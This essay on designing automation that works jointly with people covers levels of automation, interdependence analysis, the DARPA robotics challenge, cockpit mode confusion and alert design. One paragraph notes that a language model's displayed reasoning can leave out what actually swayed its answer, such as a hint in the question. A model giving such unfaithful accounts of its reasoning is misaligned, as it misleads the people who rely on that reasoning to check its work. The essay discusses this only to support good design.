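David Kaber, an industrial engineer who had helped develop one of the best-known scales of levels of automation, defended the levels in 2018 in the opening article of a journal's special issue. He conceded a good deal to critics. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports that he discussed the criticisms that levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome and do not address the right design question, among others. But he wanted to improve the levels by describing in detail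 how people respond at each one, both in normal operation and when things go wrong.

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, a reply in the same issue, Jamieson and Skraaning attribute two reasons to him: levels are handy, and they are the best thing researchers can currently offer designers, who should not have to give them up before there is a replacement.

Studies of levels of automation have also produced results that designers could use. MITRE's *Lessons Lost* cites a 1995 experiment by Endsley and Kiris that compared five levels, from manual work to full automation, and found full automation the worst. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) partly defends the use of levels. His model combines the level of automation with the stage of the work being automated, and he argues that simplifying some parts of the model and elaborating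 others would address some of Kaber's concerns.

Jamieson and Skraaning have spent twenty years running realistic simulator studies of complex process control, and they doubt that levels of automation predict much in such settings. The best evidence that levels matter comes from a review by Onnasch and others that pooled 18 experiments, only four of which used participants who were not students. Jamieson and Skraaning examined those four alongside their own experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators. As automation increased, routine performance on the main task improved in one of the five studies, got worse in another and showed no relationship in the other three. The two researchers conclude that levels may predict performance on simple laboratory tasks that students learn in a few hours, but that there is little evidence that they predict it in complex work. Five quite different studies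 are too few to show that levels have no effect on complex work, but they are enough to make the pooled result a poor basis for designing a cockpit or a control room.

Industry experience with levels of automation is mixed. Several airlines began with rigid definitions of levels for their pilots but later dropped them, because pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in combinations that do not fit an ordered scale. At a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found levels useful, and nobody said yes. Kaber could point to the car industry, whose engineering society, SAE, had adopted a scale for driving automation. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the 2016 version of this scale leaves out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, although both affect how the car moves.

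In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, Kaber (2019) has since recommended using both approaches, with levels of automation when designers first work out a concept, and coactive design, the method of Johnson and colleagues, for detailed design and for testing prototypes. This is reasonable, since a hospital or an airline has to decide roughly how much to automate before anyone can analyse the details. But Johnson and colleagues hold that designers must build in the capacity for joint work from the beginning, because it affects how the machine's algorithms work. If a team chooses the level first and then discovers that the operator cannot see enough to do what that level requires, it may have to start again.

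Jamieson and Skraaning also warn researchers not to replace levels of automation with another single idea, such as teamwork. Coactive design therefore needs its own evidence.

### An experiment on raising autonomy alone

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012), in *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, tested what happens when a machine becomes more autonomous but no better at coordinating. Twenty-four students in Delft played a computer game in which a person and a software agent collected coloured blocks from nine rooms and delivered them in a set order. Each controlled a figure on the screen and could see only the blocks in the room that figure was in. Neither could see the other.

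Every student played with four versions of the agent:

1. The student directed each movement, such as going to a room or picking up a block.
2. The student gave commands that combined several movements, such as going to a room and entering it.
3. The student told the agent to find or deliver a colour, and the agent chose which rooms to search.
4. The student told the agent to achieve the goal, and the agent did everything else itself.

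Johnson and colleagues ranked these versions by Sheridan and Verplank's levels and by how long a person can ignore a robot before it stops being productive. Levels can therefore be a convenient way to describe experimental conditions, even for their critics. The agent made no mistakes in any version. It reported when it had finished an assigned task and told the student nothing else, so any trouble would likely come from poor coordination rather than a faulty machine.

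As the agent became more autonomous, the students found it less demanding to work with and gave it fewer commands. They also found it harder to know what it was doing and what it would do next. With the fully autonomous version, a student might carry a red block towards the delivery area without knowing that the agent was already bringing another red one. This duplication hardly ever happened with the other versions, partly because only the fully autonomous agent could choose a colour for itself. The fully autonomous agent also blocked students from entering rooms far more often than the other versions did. Fifteen of the 24 students thought their team had performed best with the third version, and four chose the fully autonomous one.

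The effect on overall performance is much less clear. The average completion time was shortest with an intermediate version, as Johnson and colleagues had predicted, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.20). Times varied by about 160 seconds from one run to the next, while a typical error added about 30 seconds. Johnson and colleagues point out that 83 per cent of students (20 of 24) were not at their fastest with the fully autonomous agent. With four versions, however, one would expect 75 per cent (18 students) even if the version made no difference. The students lost ten blocks in the experiment, five of them with the fully autonomous agent, which is too few to support a conclusion.

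The experiment therefore shows that autonomy without coordination can make a machine harder to follow and cause it to get in the operator's way, even if the machine works perfectly. It does not show that the pair gets less done. No version of the agent told the student which colour it was fetching, so the experiment also cannot show whether such a message would have prevented the duplicated work.

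### Hard and soft interdependence

The message about the colour would have been useful but not necessary, since the pair could finish the game without it. Johnson and colleagues build this distinction into their definition of interdependence. They start from capacity, which is everything one party needs to do an activity competently alone: knowledge, skills, abilities, and resources such as time or battery charge. A party that lacks some of this capacity is dependent.

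Hard interdependence arises when one party cannot do the activity without the other. A robot that can lift 50 pounds needs help with anything heavier. Soft interdependence arises when a party could manage alone but the pair would work faster or more reliably together. People constantly offer this kind of help, such as by telling someone to watch a step or mentioning that it has started to rain. Johnson and colleagues say that most work in robotics has dealt with hard interdependence. Their impression is that good teams differ from great ones mainly in how they handle soft interdependence.

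In a small study with the same block game, reported in *RT4T*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues had twelve people play in teams of two to eight and let them talk freely. About 60 per cent of what they said was progress reports and news about where the blocks were, none of which the game required. This share rose when the order of the blocks became more complicated. The study shows that people choose to exchange such information, but it had no silent teams for comparison, so it doesn't show how much the information helps them.

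Meeting one dependency often creates another. A blind person who gets a guide dog must be able to tell it where to go, a need that exists only because of the dog. Decision aids have the same effect. Once a navigation service is choosing the route, the driver must be able to tell it about a change of plan, which was unnecessary when he read the map himself.

### Interdependence analysis

Johnson and colleagues offer a procedure for finding these relationships, called interdependence analysis. The designer fills in a table as follows:

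1. Break the task into steps, as in an ordinary task analysis.
2. List the capacities that each step requires, including what someone has to sense, know, decide and do.
3. List who could perform each step and who could support the performer. Then swap the roles and list the alternatives.
4. Grade each performer and each supporter with one of four colours.
5. Read off the hard and soft dependencies from the colours.
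6. For each dependency that the design will support, work out who must be able to observe, predict or direct what.
7. Choose a display, control or behaviour that meets these requirements, and check the table again after every change.

The same colour means different things for the performer and the supporter, which takes some getting used to:

| Colour | Performer | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do the step | Could make the step more efficient |
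| Yellow | Can do it, but not with complete reliability | Could make the step more reliable |
| Orange | Has some of the capacity, but not enough | Must help if the step is to succeed |
| Red | Has none of the capacity | Cannot help |

An orange supporter indicates a hard dependency, and a yellow or green one indicates a soft dependency. Where the supporter is red, the performer gets no help with the step. If that performer is also less than fully reliable, the designer has to improve it or assign the step to another performer, because no display or control will compensate for its unreliability.

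For example, a robot that Fong described in 2001 could steer around obstacles but could not always tell whether it could safely drive over one. The robot is therefore yellow as the performer of that step. A person looking at a picture of the obstacle can often tell, so the person is a yellow supporter and the dependency is soft. For this help to work, the person must be able to see the obstacle (observability), the person's answer must change what the robot does (directability), and the robot must reliably ask before it goes ahead (predictability). Fong met these requirements with a handheld computer that showed the picture, a question such as "Can I drive through?" and buttons for yes and no. If no answer came in time, the robot decided for itself.

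The analysis produced a short, specific list of requirements, none of which would have come from "the robot navigates and the person supervises". It still leaves a gap, because the robot asks only when it is uncertain. If it confidently mistakes a rock for a tuft of grass, it will drive on without asking. A careful designer would therefore add a step to the table for recognising uncertainty, and grade the robot on that too.

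The procedure depends heavily on judgement. A yellow grade could describe an aid that is right 99 times in 100 or one that is right only 60 times. The colours also do not distinguish harmless errors from fatal ones, or show how much effort the supporter would need to provide the help. Johnson and colleagues do not report whether two designers grading the same task would choose the same colours, and they admit that finding a mechanism to meet each requirement will probably remain more an art than a science. The procedure does ensure that someone considers, for every step, what each party could offer the other.

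### An invented example: a warning aid on a hospital ward

Suppose a hospital wants an aid that warns ward nurses when a patient is deteriorating. The aid receives heart rate, breathing rate and blood pressure from the monitors and has access to the drug chart. It looks for worrying trends and suggests a likely cause. The nurse can call the response team, clinicians who come to the bedside in an emergency. The example and all its grades are invented.

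| Step | Performer | Supporter | Dependency | What the design must provide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the trend | Aid, yellow: it misses some trends and takes some loose sensors for real changes | Nurse, yellow: can check a doubtful reading | Soft | The nurse can see which readings led to the warning, and can make the aid discard a false one |
| Judge the cause | Aid, orange: it has no information from the bedside | Nurse, orange: knows that the patient is in pain, say, or has just been walking | Hard | The aid shows what information it lacks and always asks for it before suggesting a cause; the nurse can enter it in a few seconds and see the suggestion change |
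| Call the response team | Nurse, green: can make the call alone | Aid, green: can save time by filling in the location and recent readings | Soft | The nurse can read and correct the message, and can rely on the aid never to send it unprompted |

The second row shows that the aid can't do its share of the work without information from the nurse. If the nurse is busy with another patient, the aid has no sound basis for naming a cause. A designer who simply divided the tasks, giving detection and diagnosis to the aid and the telephone call to the nurse, might overlook this and build an aid that names a cause anyway.

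The designer should then swap the roles. If the nurse judges the cause, the nurse might be yellow as performer, since a tired person can overlook a drug the patient started yesterday. The aid becomes a yellow supporter that lists recent changes to the patient's drugs. The dependency is now soft, and the nurse no longer has to type in observations during an emergency. The earlier dependency came from how the roles were assigned rather than from the work itself, and the designer may well prefer the new assignment.

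The roles in the first row can also be swapped. A nurse who visits each patient every few hours can't detect trends reliably, and the aid could help by watching between visits. This arrangement keeps the nurse's rounds as a second source of evidence. If the hospital cut back the rounds because it had bought the aid, the nurse could contribute less when the aid missed something, and the yellow grade for the nurse's support would no longer be accurate.

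Now suppose a manager proposes to save another minute by having the aid call the response team itself when the readings pass a threshold. This would affect more than the third row. The aid would become the performer, but whether to call depends on information it may not have, such as whether a doctor is already at the bedside or whether the patient has refused intensive treatment. The aid is therefore graded orange as performer and the nurse orange as supporter, and a soft dependency has become a hard one. The nurse has to know that a call is about to go out and have the time and means to stop it. False trends from the first row also matter more, because a loose sensor could now trigger a call to a team that another patient needs.

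Johnson and colleagues ask for this kind of recheck. They relate it to what Christoffersen and Woods call the substitution myth, the belief that a machine can take over one part of a job and leave the rest unchanged. They learned this themselves when they scripted one of their robot's movements and so removed the operator's chance to check its grip.

### The Virtual Robotics Challenge

That robot was simulated. In 2013 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held the Virtual Robotics Challenge as the first stage of a competition to develop robots for disaster work. Johnson and colleagues used coactive design on the team from the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) in Florida, and the contest is their main evidence for the method.

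Twenty-six teams from eight countries qualified. Each remotely operated the same simulated humanoid robot through three tasks: walking over mud, hills and debris; picking up a hose, attaching it to a spigot and turning a valve; and getting into a car, driving it along a road with obstacles and getting out. Each task had five versions, with a limit of 30 minutes per attempt, and the teams did not know the details beforehand. DARPA delayed communication with the robot by at least 500 milliseconds. It also limited how much data the teams could send, to encourage them to build robots that needed less help.

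The IHMC team accepted a penalty for sending more data so that its operator could take part in the work. It used interdependence analysis to decide where the operator's help was worth having. For picking up the hose, its decisions included the following:

- Half a second of delay made it impossible for the operator to help the robot keep its balance. The robot had to manage each step alone, so the team put a great deal of work into its walking software.
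- The operator could recognise the hose easily and the robot could not. The team did not try to write recognition software and let the operator mark the hose on the screen instead.
- Neither the robot nor the operator could position the hand reliably every time. The team supported both ways of doing it, so that if one failed they could try the other.

To mark the hose, the operator placed a virtual copy of it in a three-dimensional model of the scene. As errors built up in the robot's estimate of its own position, the copy drifted away from the hose in the camera image. The operator could therefore see the error and correct it by dragging the copy back, and did so 34 times over the five hose runs.

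Operators gave 99 per cent of arm commands through a virtual arm, which turned red if the real arm could not reach a position. For the other 1 per cent, they controlled individual joints directly, a much more laborious method that the team could easily have removed as redundant. Three of the five runs would have failed without direct joint control. How often operators use a control is therefore a poor guide to whether they need it.

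IHMC won with 52 of a possible 60 points. Worcester Polytechnic Institute came second with 39 and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology third with 34. The winning robot fell 12 times, as often as the runner-up's. Johnson and colleagues attribute the score to the team's ability to recover from such setbacks. In one driving run, the car left the road and the automatic method of selecting reverse failed because the jolt had shifted the robot in its seat. The operator could see what had happened and put the car into reverse another way.

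The result shows that a team can use the method to build a complex system in the contest's nine months, and that such a system can do very well. It doesn't show how much of the 13-point lead came from the method, because the teams also differed in their programmers, operators and quality of walking software, and nobody built a second IHMC system without interdependence analysis. Other teams may have planned just as carefully around their operators under a different name. Johnson and colleagues, who have an obvious interest in the method, acknowledge that a creative designer could have come up with the same features without it. They claim that the method makes such designs repeatable and provides criteria for judging them. One could test this by giving two groups of designers the same task and only one group the table.

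In the finals in June 2015, the teams used physical robots on a course of eight tasks. IHMC came second to a team from the South Korean university KAIST. Both completed all the tasks, KAIST in about 44 minutes and IHMC in about 50. KAIST's robot could kneel and roll on wheels where the ground was flat, while IHMC's had to walk everywhere, so the difference in time may have been due more to the robots than to how well each team worked with them.

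## Making the aid's state and limits visible

In the Virtual Robotics Challenge, IHMC's operator could easily see and correct an error in the robot's estimate of its own position because the virtual hose no longer lined up with the real one. Cockpit automation has often given pilots much less information. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) lists questions pilots ask about it, such as "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?" A mode is a setting that determines how the machine interprets an instruction and what it does by itself.

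The answers are often somewhere in the cockpit, so Woods and Sarter distinguish observability from the availability of data. Data are available if they are present somewhere in some form. Observability concerns the mental work an operator must do to interpret them. It depends partly on the operator, who has to know when to look for what, and partly on the display, which has to guide attention. Woods and Sarter propose the demanding test that a good display helps people notice more than they were looking for or expecting.

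Flight computers have tended to make their state hard to see. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, describes their "keyhole property". The computer holds far more information than it can show at once, so pilots must realise that they need a particular item and remember where it is in the menus. Olson also cites a simulator study in which nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened a page containing evidence of an error missed the evidence because the page was full of similar-looking numbers.

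### The deleted altitude limits

The simulator study by Sarter and Woods shows why it matters when an operator notices a signal. A change of runway deleted the altitude limits, and 14 of the 18 pilots (78 per cent) detected the deletion, but only 2 (11 per cent) did so early enough for the knowledge to be of use. Measuring only whether pilots detected the deletion would have overstated the display's success.

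Olson explains that some flight computers delete the altitude limits after a runway change because the limits may no longer be appropriate, and an outdated limit could also cause trouble. But he also reports that pilots in highly automated cockpits have moved away from scanning all their instruments. Instead, they tend to check the indications that should confirm what they expect the automation to do. Since they do not expect a runway change to remove the altitude limits, they often do not check for it.

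Woods and Sarter's wider research helps explain why so many pilots noticed too late. Crews generally discover a misunderstanding from the aircraft's behaviour, not from the automation displays. They see the aircraft fly past the point where it should have started to descend, or through an altitude where it should have levelled off, and by then they may have little time to recover.

A different error produced a similar result in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (Johnson and Pritchett, 1995), a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study in which 12 airline pilots flew approaches in a mode that holds a chosen angle of descent. During one approach, an experimenter switched the aircraft to a mode that holds a chosen rate of descent instead. The aircraft began to descend too fast, and 10 of the 12 pilots did not detect this before it was well below the intended path,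 although they were monitoring the approach on two sets of displays.

Confusing these modes can be fatal. In January 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed on its approach to Strasbourg after the crew tried to set a descent angle of 3.0 degrees. According to Olson, the autopilot, because of its active mode, treated the entry as a command to descend at 3,300 feet per minute. At an approach speed of 140 knots, an aircraft on a three-degree path descends at only about 740 feet per minute.

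Like the runway study, the experiment by Johnson and Pritchett tested one awkward moment, so its failure rate is weak evidence of how often pilots fail on ordinary flights. *Team play with a powerful and independent agent* (2000), which reports a simulation of full flights on the A320, describes such lapses as a symptom of poor coordination between people and machines, not simply a pilot problem. Woods and Sarter found that telling pilots to watch the mode indications closely, or to call out changes in them, is generally ineffective.

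### Events, future states and patterns

Before Christoffersen and Woods made observability a requirement in 2002, Woods and Sarter had worked out what feedback it requires. The feedback should draw attention to events and transitions, show what should happen next and when, and use patterns that people can check at a glance. The displays in this table are invented, except for the side view of the descent, which develops a suggestion by Woods and Sarter.

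| What the feedback shows | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Events | Two indications disappear when the pilot changes the runway | A message reads "3 altitude limits removed", and the old limits stay on the display, crossed out, until the pilot accepts or restores them |
| Future states | A label gives the current descent mode | A side view of the descent marks where the aircraft will start down and how high it will be at each point |
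| Patterns | A ward monitor lists heart rate, breathing rate and blood pressure as numbers | The monitor plots each measure against the patient's usual range, so that a nurse can see all three drifting at once |

The message about the altitude limits works because it reports a change. If the display showed only the current state, the pilot would have to remember the previous one. The side view would help with the two modes that Johnson and Pritchett studied, since a line that meets the ground short of the runway is much harder to overlook than a small label. On the ward, the nurse could compare the three measures without having to remember what is normal for each patient.

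Woods and Sarter cite the moving map as proof that such displays can work. It shows the crew where the aircraft is and where it is heading, in a form they can check quickly. A good display for the descent is harder to design because it has to represent three dimensions of space as well as time. Woods and Sarter do not discuss one danger of showing a predicted path. The path is correct only if the present instructions stand, and drawing it with no sign of uncertainty could make a pilot forget that air traffic control may change them.

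Their evidence is much stronger on the problem than on the remedy. Simulator studies, surveys, incident reports and conversations with pilots and instructors all indicated that the existing feedback was poor. But they did not test the new displays, and called on manufacturers, airlines and regulators to develop prototypes. Progress since then seems to have been slow. In *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, Woods (2025) promotes "What's Next" diagrams, which help people track what several software agents are about to do, but notes that these exist as custom examples, without tools for producing them at scale.

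### Showing that the aid is near its limits

An operator also needs to know when the aid is having difficulty. Automation can hide this by compensating for a problem without showing it. For example, if ice builds up on one wing, the autopilot may hold the aircraft level with larger and larger corrections. The crew notice nothing unusual until the autopilot can correct no further, and then have to take over an aircraft that is already hard to control. Woods and Sarter observe that a human pilot in a well-coordinated crew would have mentioned the growing effort. In an open cockpit, a colleague might also have seen it.

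They want displays to indicate when the automation is having trouble with the situation, when it is taking extreme action or moving towards the end of its range, and when it is competing with someone else for control. At Nagoya in 1994, a copilot accidentally engaged the mode for abandoning a landing. The autopilot used one set of controls to raise the nose while the pilots used another to continue down. Olson reports that the pilots could not work out why the aircraft was so difficult to fly. It crashed, killing 264 people.

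According to Woods and Sarter, a simple alarm at a fixed threshold isn't enough for this purpose because designers often set it too early or too late. Suppose a car's lane-keeping system can apply up to 100 units of steering correction in a crosswind, and an alarm sounds at 90. If the wind builds and the correction rises by 1 unit per second, the driver has 10 seconds after the alarm before the system reaches its limit. At 10 units per second, the driver has 1 second. Lowering the threshold to 50 extends these times to 50 seconds and 5 seconds, but the alarm then also sounds when a breeze holds the correction at a harmless 60.

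The designer could instead estimate the time remaining:

time to limit = (maximum correction − current correction) ÷ rate of increase

The car might always show the size of the correction on a small gauge, add a message when the correction is unusually large, and sound an alarm when the time to the limit falls close to the time a driver needs to take over. Woods and Sarter recommend this kind of gradual escalation. A brief gust can cause a jump in the rate used to estimate the time to the limit and set off a false alarm. The designer would therefore have to smooth the measurements, which delays the warning a little.

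Some limits are harder to show because the aid cannot detect them. Woods recalls the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning about literal-minded machines, which cannot determine whether their model of the world matches the world they are in. Such a machine may act correctly according to its model and still do something dangerous.

The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, followed this pattern. False readings from a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and a new automated system repeatedly pushed it down. Before the first crash, the pilots did not know the system existed. An alert meant to warn pilots when the aircraft's sensors disagreed did not work on about 80 per cent of the fleet.

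An aid should show the information it is using as well as its conclusions. A navigation service with an old map cannot warn the driver that a road closed this morning, but it can show when it last updated its information about that road. A driver who sees a date from last month has a reason to pay attention to a "road closed" sign, or to a passenger who heard about the closure on the radio.

Adding a second machine to monitor the first is only a partial safeguard. Woods summarises a recent reanalysis by Rayo and others of 18 aviation incidents and accidents. Systems meant to deal with failures sometimes missed them, which delayed or misled the crew, and false alerts led crews to take the wrong action. Woods also observes that people supervising automation that monitors other automation need to see more, because they have to judge both systems. The 18 cases all involved serious trouble, so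 they show how such safeguards can fail but not how often they succeed.

### Explanations and stated confidence

An explanation can make an aid's advice more persuasive without helping the operator to judge it. So even if poor feedback causes surprises, it doesn't follow that an aid should disclose as much as possible, including its reasons and how sure it is. Woods mentions a study in which explanations did not improve joint performance, and in which help from AI had both good and bad effects as the difficulty of the problems varied.

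In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people who had answered clarifying questions accepted more faulty advice. Like explanations, such questions are signs of understanding, so the result is a further reason for caution.

An explanation is useful if it would look different when the advice was wrong. Suppose a navigation service is right about the fastest route 80 times in 100 and always adds "based on current traffic conditions". Because the words are the same for good and bad advice, they give the driver no reason to be more than 80 per cent confident in any particular route. If the words make drivers accept routes they would otherwise have questioned, drivers will follow more bad routes as well as more good ones. "Avoiding an accident on the bridge, reported 50 minutes ago" is better, because a driver who has just seen traffic moving freely on the bridge can reject the advice.

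Stated confidence has to meet two conditions. It should be calibrated, meaning that advice given with 80 per cent confidence turns out to be right about 80 per cent of the time. It should also separate the cases that are likely to be right from those that are not. Imagine two aids that each make 100 recommendations and get 80 right:

| | Stated confidence | Errors | Errors among the 25 recommendations checked |
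|---|---|---|---|
| Aid A | 80% for all 100 | 20 | About 5, if the operator picks 25 at random |
| Aid B | 96% for 75 of them, 32% for the other 25 | 3 among the 75, 17 among the 25 | 17, if the operator checks the 25 doubtful ones |

Both aids are perfectly calibrated and equally accurate, but the operator can use B's confidence to decide which recommendations to check. The calculation assumes that the operator has time to check 25 recommendations and would recognise an error, and that conditions resemble those in which the aid's accuracy was measured. A navigation service may be 99 per cent confident that a route is the fastest according to its map, but the figure means little if the map is wrong.

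The operator may not want a single best answer. Someone who must catch a flight needs a 99 per cent chance of arriving on time, and so has to leave earlier than someone meeting a friend, for whom an 80 per cent chance is enough. A navigation service that showed the departure time for each probability would let both of them decide when to leave, which the average journey time does not.

Language models can display apparent reasoning along with an answer, but this text is not a reliable record of what produced the answer. The model generates the reasoning in much the same way as the answer, and the reasoning may omit things that influenced the result. For example, a hint in the wording of a question might sway the model, which could then give a plausible reason that doesn't mention the hint. The operator can still check the reasoning for mistakes, such as a wrong date or a missed requirement.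 Finding none is weak evidence that the answer is sound, and comparing the answer with a source the model did not write is a better check.

### How much to show

A designer who wants to provide enough observability, rather than as much as possible, has to decide what to leave out. *Interdependence as a Framework for Common Ground in Joint activity* suggests asking who needs to share what information with whom, and when that information is relevant.

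On the imaginary hospital ward, a nurse checking a doubtful warning needs to see the readings behind it. A table of how heavily the software weighted each reading would not help the nurse do this, but it might be what an engineer needs to investigate why the aid keeps giving false warnings.

This approach depends on the designer foreseeing what the operator will need, but Woods and Sarter judge a display by whether it helps people notice what they did not expect. A display limited to the known requirements could fail that test. Moving everything else into menus only partly solves the problem, because it recreates the keyhole that Olson describes. A reasonable compromise is to keep a simple overview of the whole situation always visible, even if the analysis found no specific use for parts of it, and to put the details one step away. Only trials with operators can show whether a particular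 overview is good enough.

### When a signal should interrupt

The 2004 list of challenges for automation included making machines' status and intentions obvious. A summary of the list, *Ten challenges for making automation a 'team player' in joint human-agent activity* (2020), notes that this runs counter to some advice to developers, which is to build systems that people barely notice. But any display competes for attention with the rest of the operator's work, and the pilots' complaints that Woods and Sarter collected include "Stop interrupting me while I am busy."

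Woods and Sarter's "escalation principle" holds that the worse the trouble or the faster the pace, the more people have to monitor, communicate and seek information. A machine that adds to this work tends to do so when they have the least capacity to spare. A loud, continuous warning may be accurate and still prevent a crew from dealing with something more serious.

Woods and Sarter ask designers to decide how strongly a signal should capture attention compared with other signals, when it should appear given what else is going on, and how much it should convey and in how much detail. They do not give values for these and expect designers to find them by testing prototypes with crews.

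A rough calculation can help a designer choose where to start. Let *p* be the probability that a warning is genuine, *D* the harm that the operator would prevent by hearing it now instead of at the next natural pause, and *C* the harm that the interruption itself is likely to cause. Interrupting is worthwhile if

*p* × *D* > *C*

Suppose the ward aid examines 1,000 hours of patient data, and a patient deteriorates in 10 of them. The aid detects 9 of the 10 and gives a false warning in about 50 of the other 990 hours (5 per cent). It therefore produces about 59 warnings, of which 9 are genuine, so *p* is about 15 per cent. Suppose also that a nurse is preparing another patient's injection, that interrupting would cause 2 units of harm on average, and that a prompt response to a genuine warning would prevent 20. The expected benefit of interrupting is about 3 units, which exceeds the expected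 harm of 2, so the aid should interrupt.

But about five in every six warnings are false, and nurses may learn to ignore some of them. If they respond promptly to only half, the expected benefit falls to about 1.5 units, too little to justify the interruption. A small improvement in the false-warning rate could therefore do more good than a louder alarm. A hospital would struggle to put figures on *D* and *C*, but the formula shows which quantities need to be estimated.

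The form of the signal should fit what the operator has to do next. When a warning is urgent, the nurse needs the bed number and the abnormal reading, and can read the reasons later on a screen. A minor change might appear on the overview without sound.

Designers also have to consider all the signals together. Woods and Sarter warn against adding a new indication for each problem as it comes to light, because this adds data and makes the part that matters harder to find. The reanalysis of 18 aviation cases likewise found that too many alerts can hide the cues a crew needs to diagnose what the automation is doing wrong.

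### What the aid can observe of the operator

An aid could time its interruptions better if it could detect how busy the operator was, which is one reason to require machines to interpret the operator's signals. *Ten challenges* relates this requirement to the Mirror Principle, according to which every participant in a complex system models both the work and the other participants.

Even people have difficulty reading each other. In the simulated fuel leak, the captain did not realise how hard the first officer was working to hold the aircraft level. A machine that judged workload by how steadily the aircraft was flying would have made the same mistake, because only the first officer's effort kept it steady. His heart rate or eye movements might have revealed the strain, but not whether he was worried about the fuel or struggling with the controls.

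Intentions are harder still to infer, and acting on a wrong guess can cause the surprises that better sensing is supposed to prevent. Woods and Sarter identify "indirect mode changes" as a major factor in coordination failures between pilots and automation. The system changes its behaviour based on its interpretation of the pilot's input, its internal logic and what its sensors detect. The software deleted the altitude limits in a similar way. When the pilot asked for a different runway, it acted as though the pilot no longer wanted the limits.

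The effect of a wrong guess therefore depends on what the aid does with it. If the aid holds back a minor message because the nurse seems busy, a wrong guess causes a short delay. If it takes over part of the work, the nurse may not realise that the division of labour has changed. Designers can let the aid delay minor messages quite freely, but before it takes over any work, it should show what it has inferred and let the nurse correct it. A button for "busy, urgent warnings only" would be a clearer signal than anything a sensor could pick up, although a nurse in an emergency may not have a hand free to press it.

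## Making the aid's behaviour predictable

An operator may see what an aid is doing and still not know what it will do next. *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) describes a three-year study of crews at two US airlines flying the Boeing 757, a highly automated aircraft for its time. Wiener's cockpit observations are the usual source for three questions that pilots ask about automation: "What's it doing now?", "Why is it doing that?" and "What will it do next?"

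These questions arose even though the equipment worked "as advertised", as Wiener reports in *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*. Pilots had less physical work, but more planning, monitoring and choosing between alternatives. These mental tasks are harder if the pilot cannot anticipate what the automation will do, however well it works.

Operators need to predict both what the aid will do and where it will be wrong, and they can do one without the other. For example, a driver who knows that a navigation service always picks the fastest route on its map can predict its recommendations, but if he doesn't know that the map is out of date around new housing, he will still follow it into a dead end. Another driver may know that the service is unreliable near new housing but not which way it will send her through the town centre.

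### Predictable and legible action

Robotics researchers have studied the prediction of actions most precisely. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that people often confuse. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently from the motion.

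Suppose a robot clearing a table reaches for one of two bottles that stand close together. Most people would expect its hand to go straight to the bottle, so a straight reach is predictable. But for much of that reach, an observer can't tell which bottle the hand is heading for. If the hand swings out to the side, away from the wrong bottle, the observer can tell sooner, although the path is no longer the expected one.

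Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, give formulas for both properties. They assume that the observer expects the robot to act efficiently, and they represent efficiency by a cost *C*, such as the length of the path. The predictability of a path *ξ* is

predictability(*ξ*) = exp(−*C*[*ξ*])

The cheapest path therefore has the highest score. For legibility, the observer has seen the robot move from its start *S* to its current position *Q*, and judges how probable each possible goal *G* is:

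P(*G* | path so far) ∝ P(*G*) × exp(−(*C*[*S*→*Q*] + *V*<sub>G</sub>(*Q*) − *V*<sub>G</sub>(*S*)))

Here P(*G*) is how likely the observer thought the goal was beforehand, and *V*<sub>G</sub> is the lowest possible cost of reaching the goal from a given point. The expression inside the exponential measures the detour, or how much more it costs to reach *G* by way of *Q* than by the best path from the start. A goal that would involve a long detour is improbable. The legibility score is an average, over the whole motion, of the probability that the observer gives to the true goal *G*\*:

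legibility(*ξ*) = ∫ P(*G*\* | path up to time *t*) *f*(*t*) d*t* ÷ ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*

The weight *f*(*t*) is larger near the beginning, because an early inference is more useful than a late one.

In an invented example, both bottles are 10 units from the hand and equally likely to be its target. After a straight reach of 4 units towards the right-hand bottle, the hand is 6 units from that bottle and 6.5 from the other. The detours are 0 and 0.5, so the right-hand bottle has a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−0.5)), or about 62 per cent. If the hand swings outwards instead, it might travel 4.2 units and be 6.3 from the right-hand bottle and 7.6 from the other. The detours are then 0.5 and 1.8, and the probability rises to 79 per cent. But the complete path is at least half a unit longer, which lowers its predictability score by about 40 per cent.

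Dragan and Srinivasa tested the distinction with 432 people online, using videos of a moving point, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human. Some participants drew the path they expected and then rated, on a seven-point scale, how well the video matched it. The direct path scored 0.8 points higher on average than the exaggerated one. Other participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. On a score that combined speed and correctness, the exaggerated path averaged 6.75 and the direct path 5.73, while random guessing would have scored 2.5. Both effects were small, and the choice of path accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in scores.

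HERB's direct path was no more predictable than its exaggerated one. Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people how they expected the robot to reach for the bottle, and all five imagined something different. One thought its hand was too big and would knock over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. The predictability formula works only if the designer knows what operators consider efficient, and operators may disagree.

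Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, found that exaggerating a robot's motion made it more legible as long as the motion stayed within a set bound on unpredictability. Beyond that bound, people found the motion confusing and became less confident about the robot's goal. Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, later tested legible motion in a physical task that people and a robot did together. The results suggest that it improved their performance and people's trust and comfort.

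### Predictable and legible recommendations

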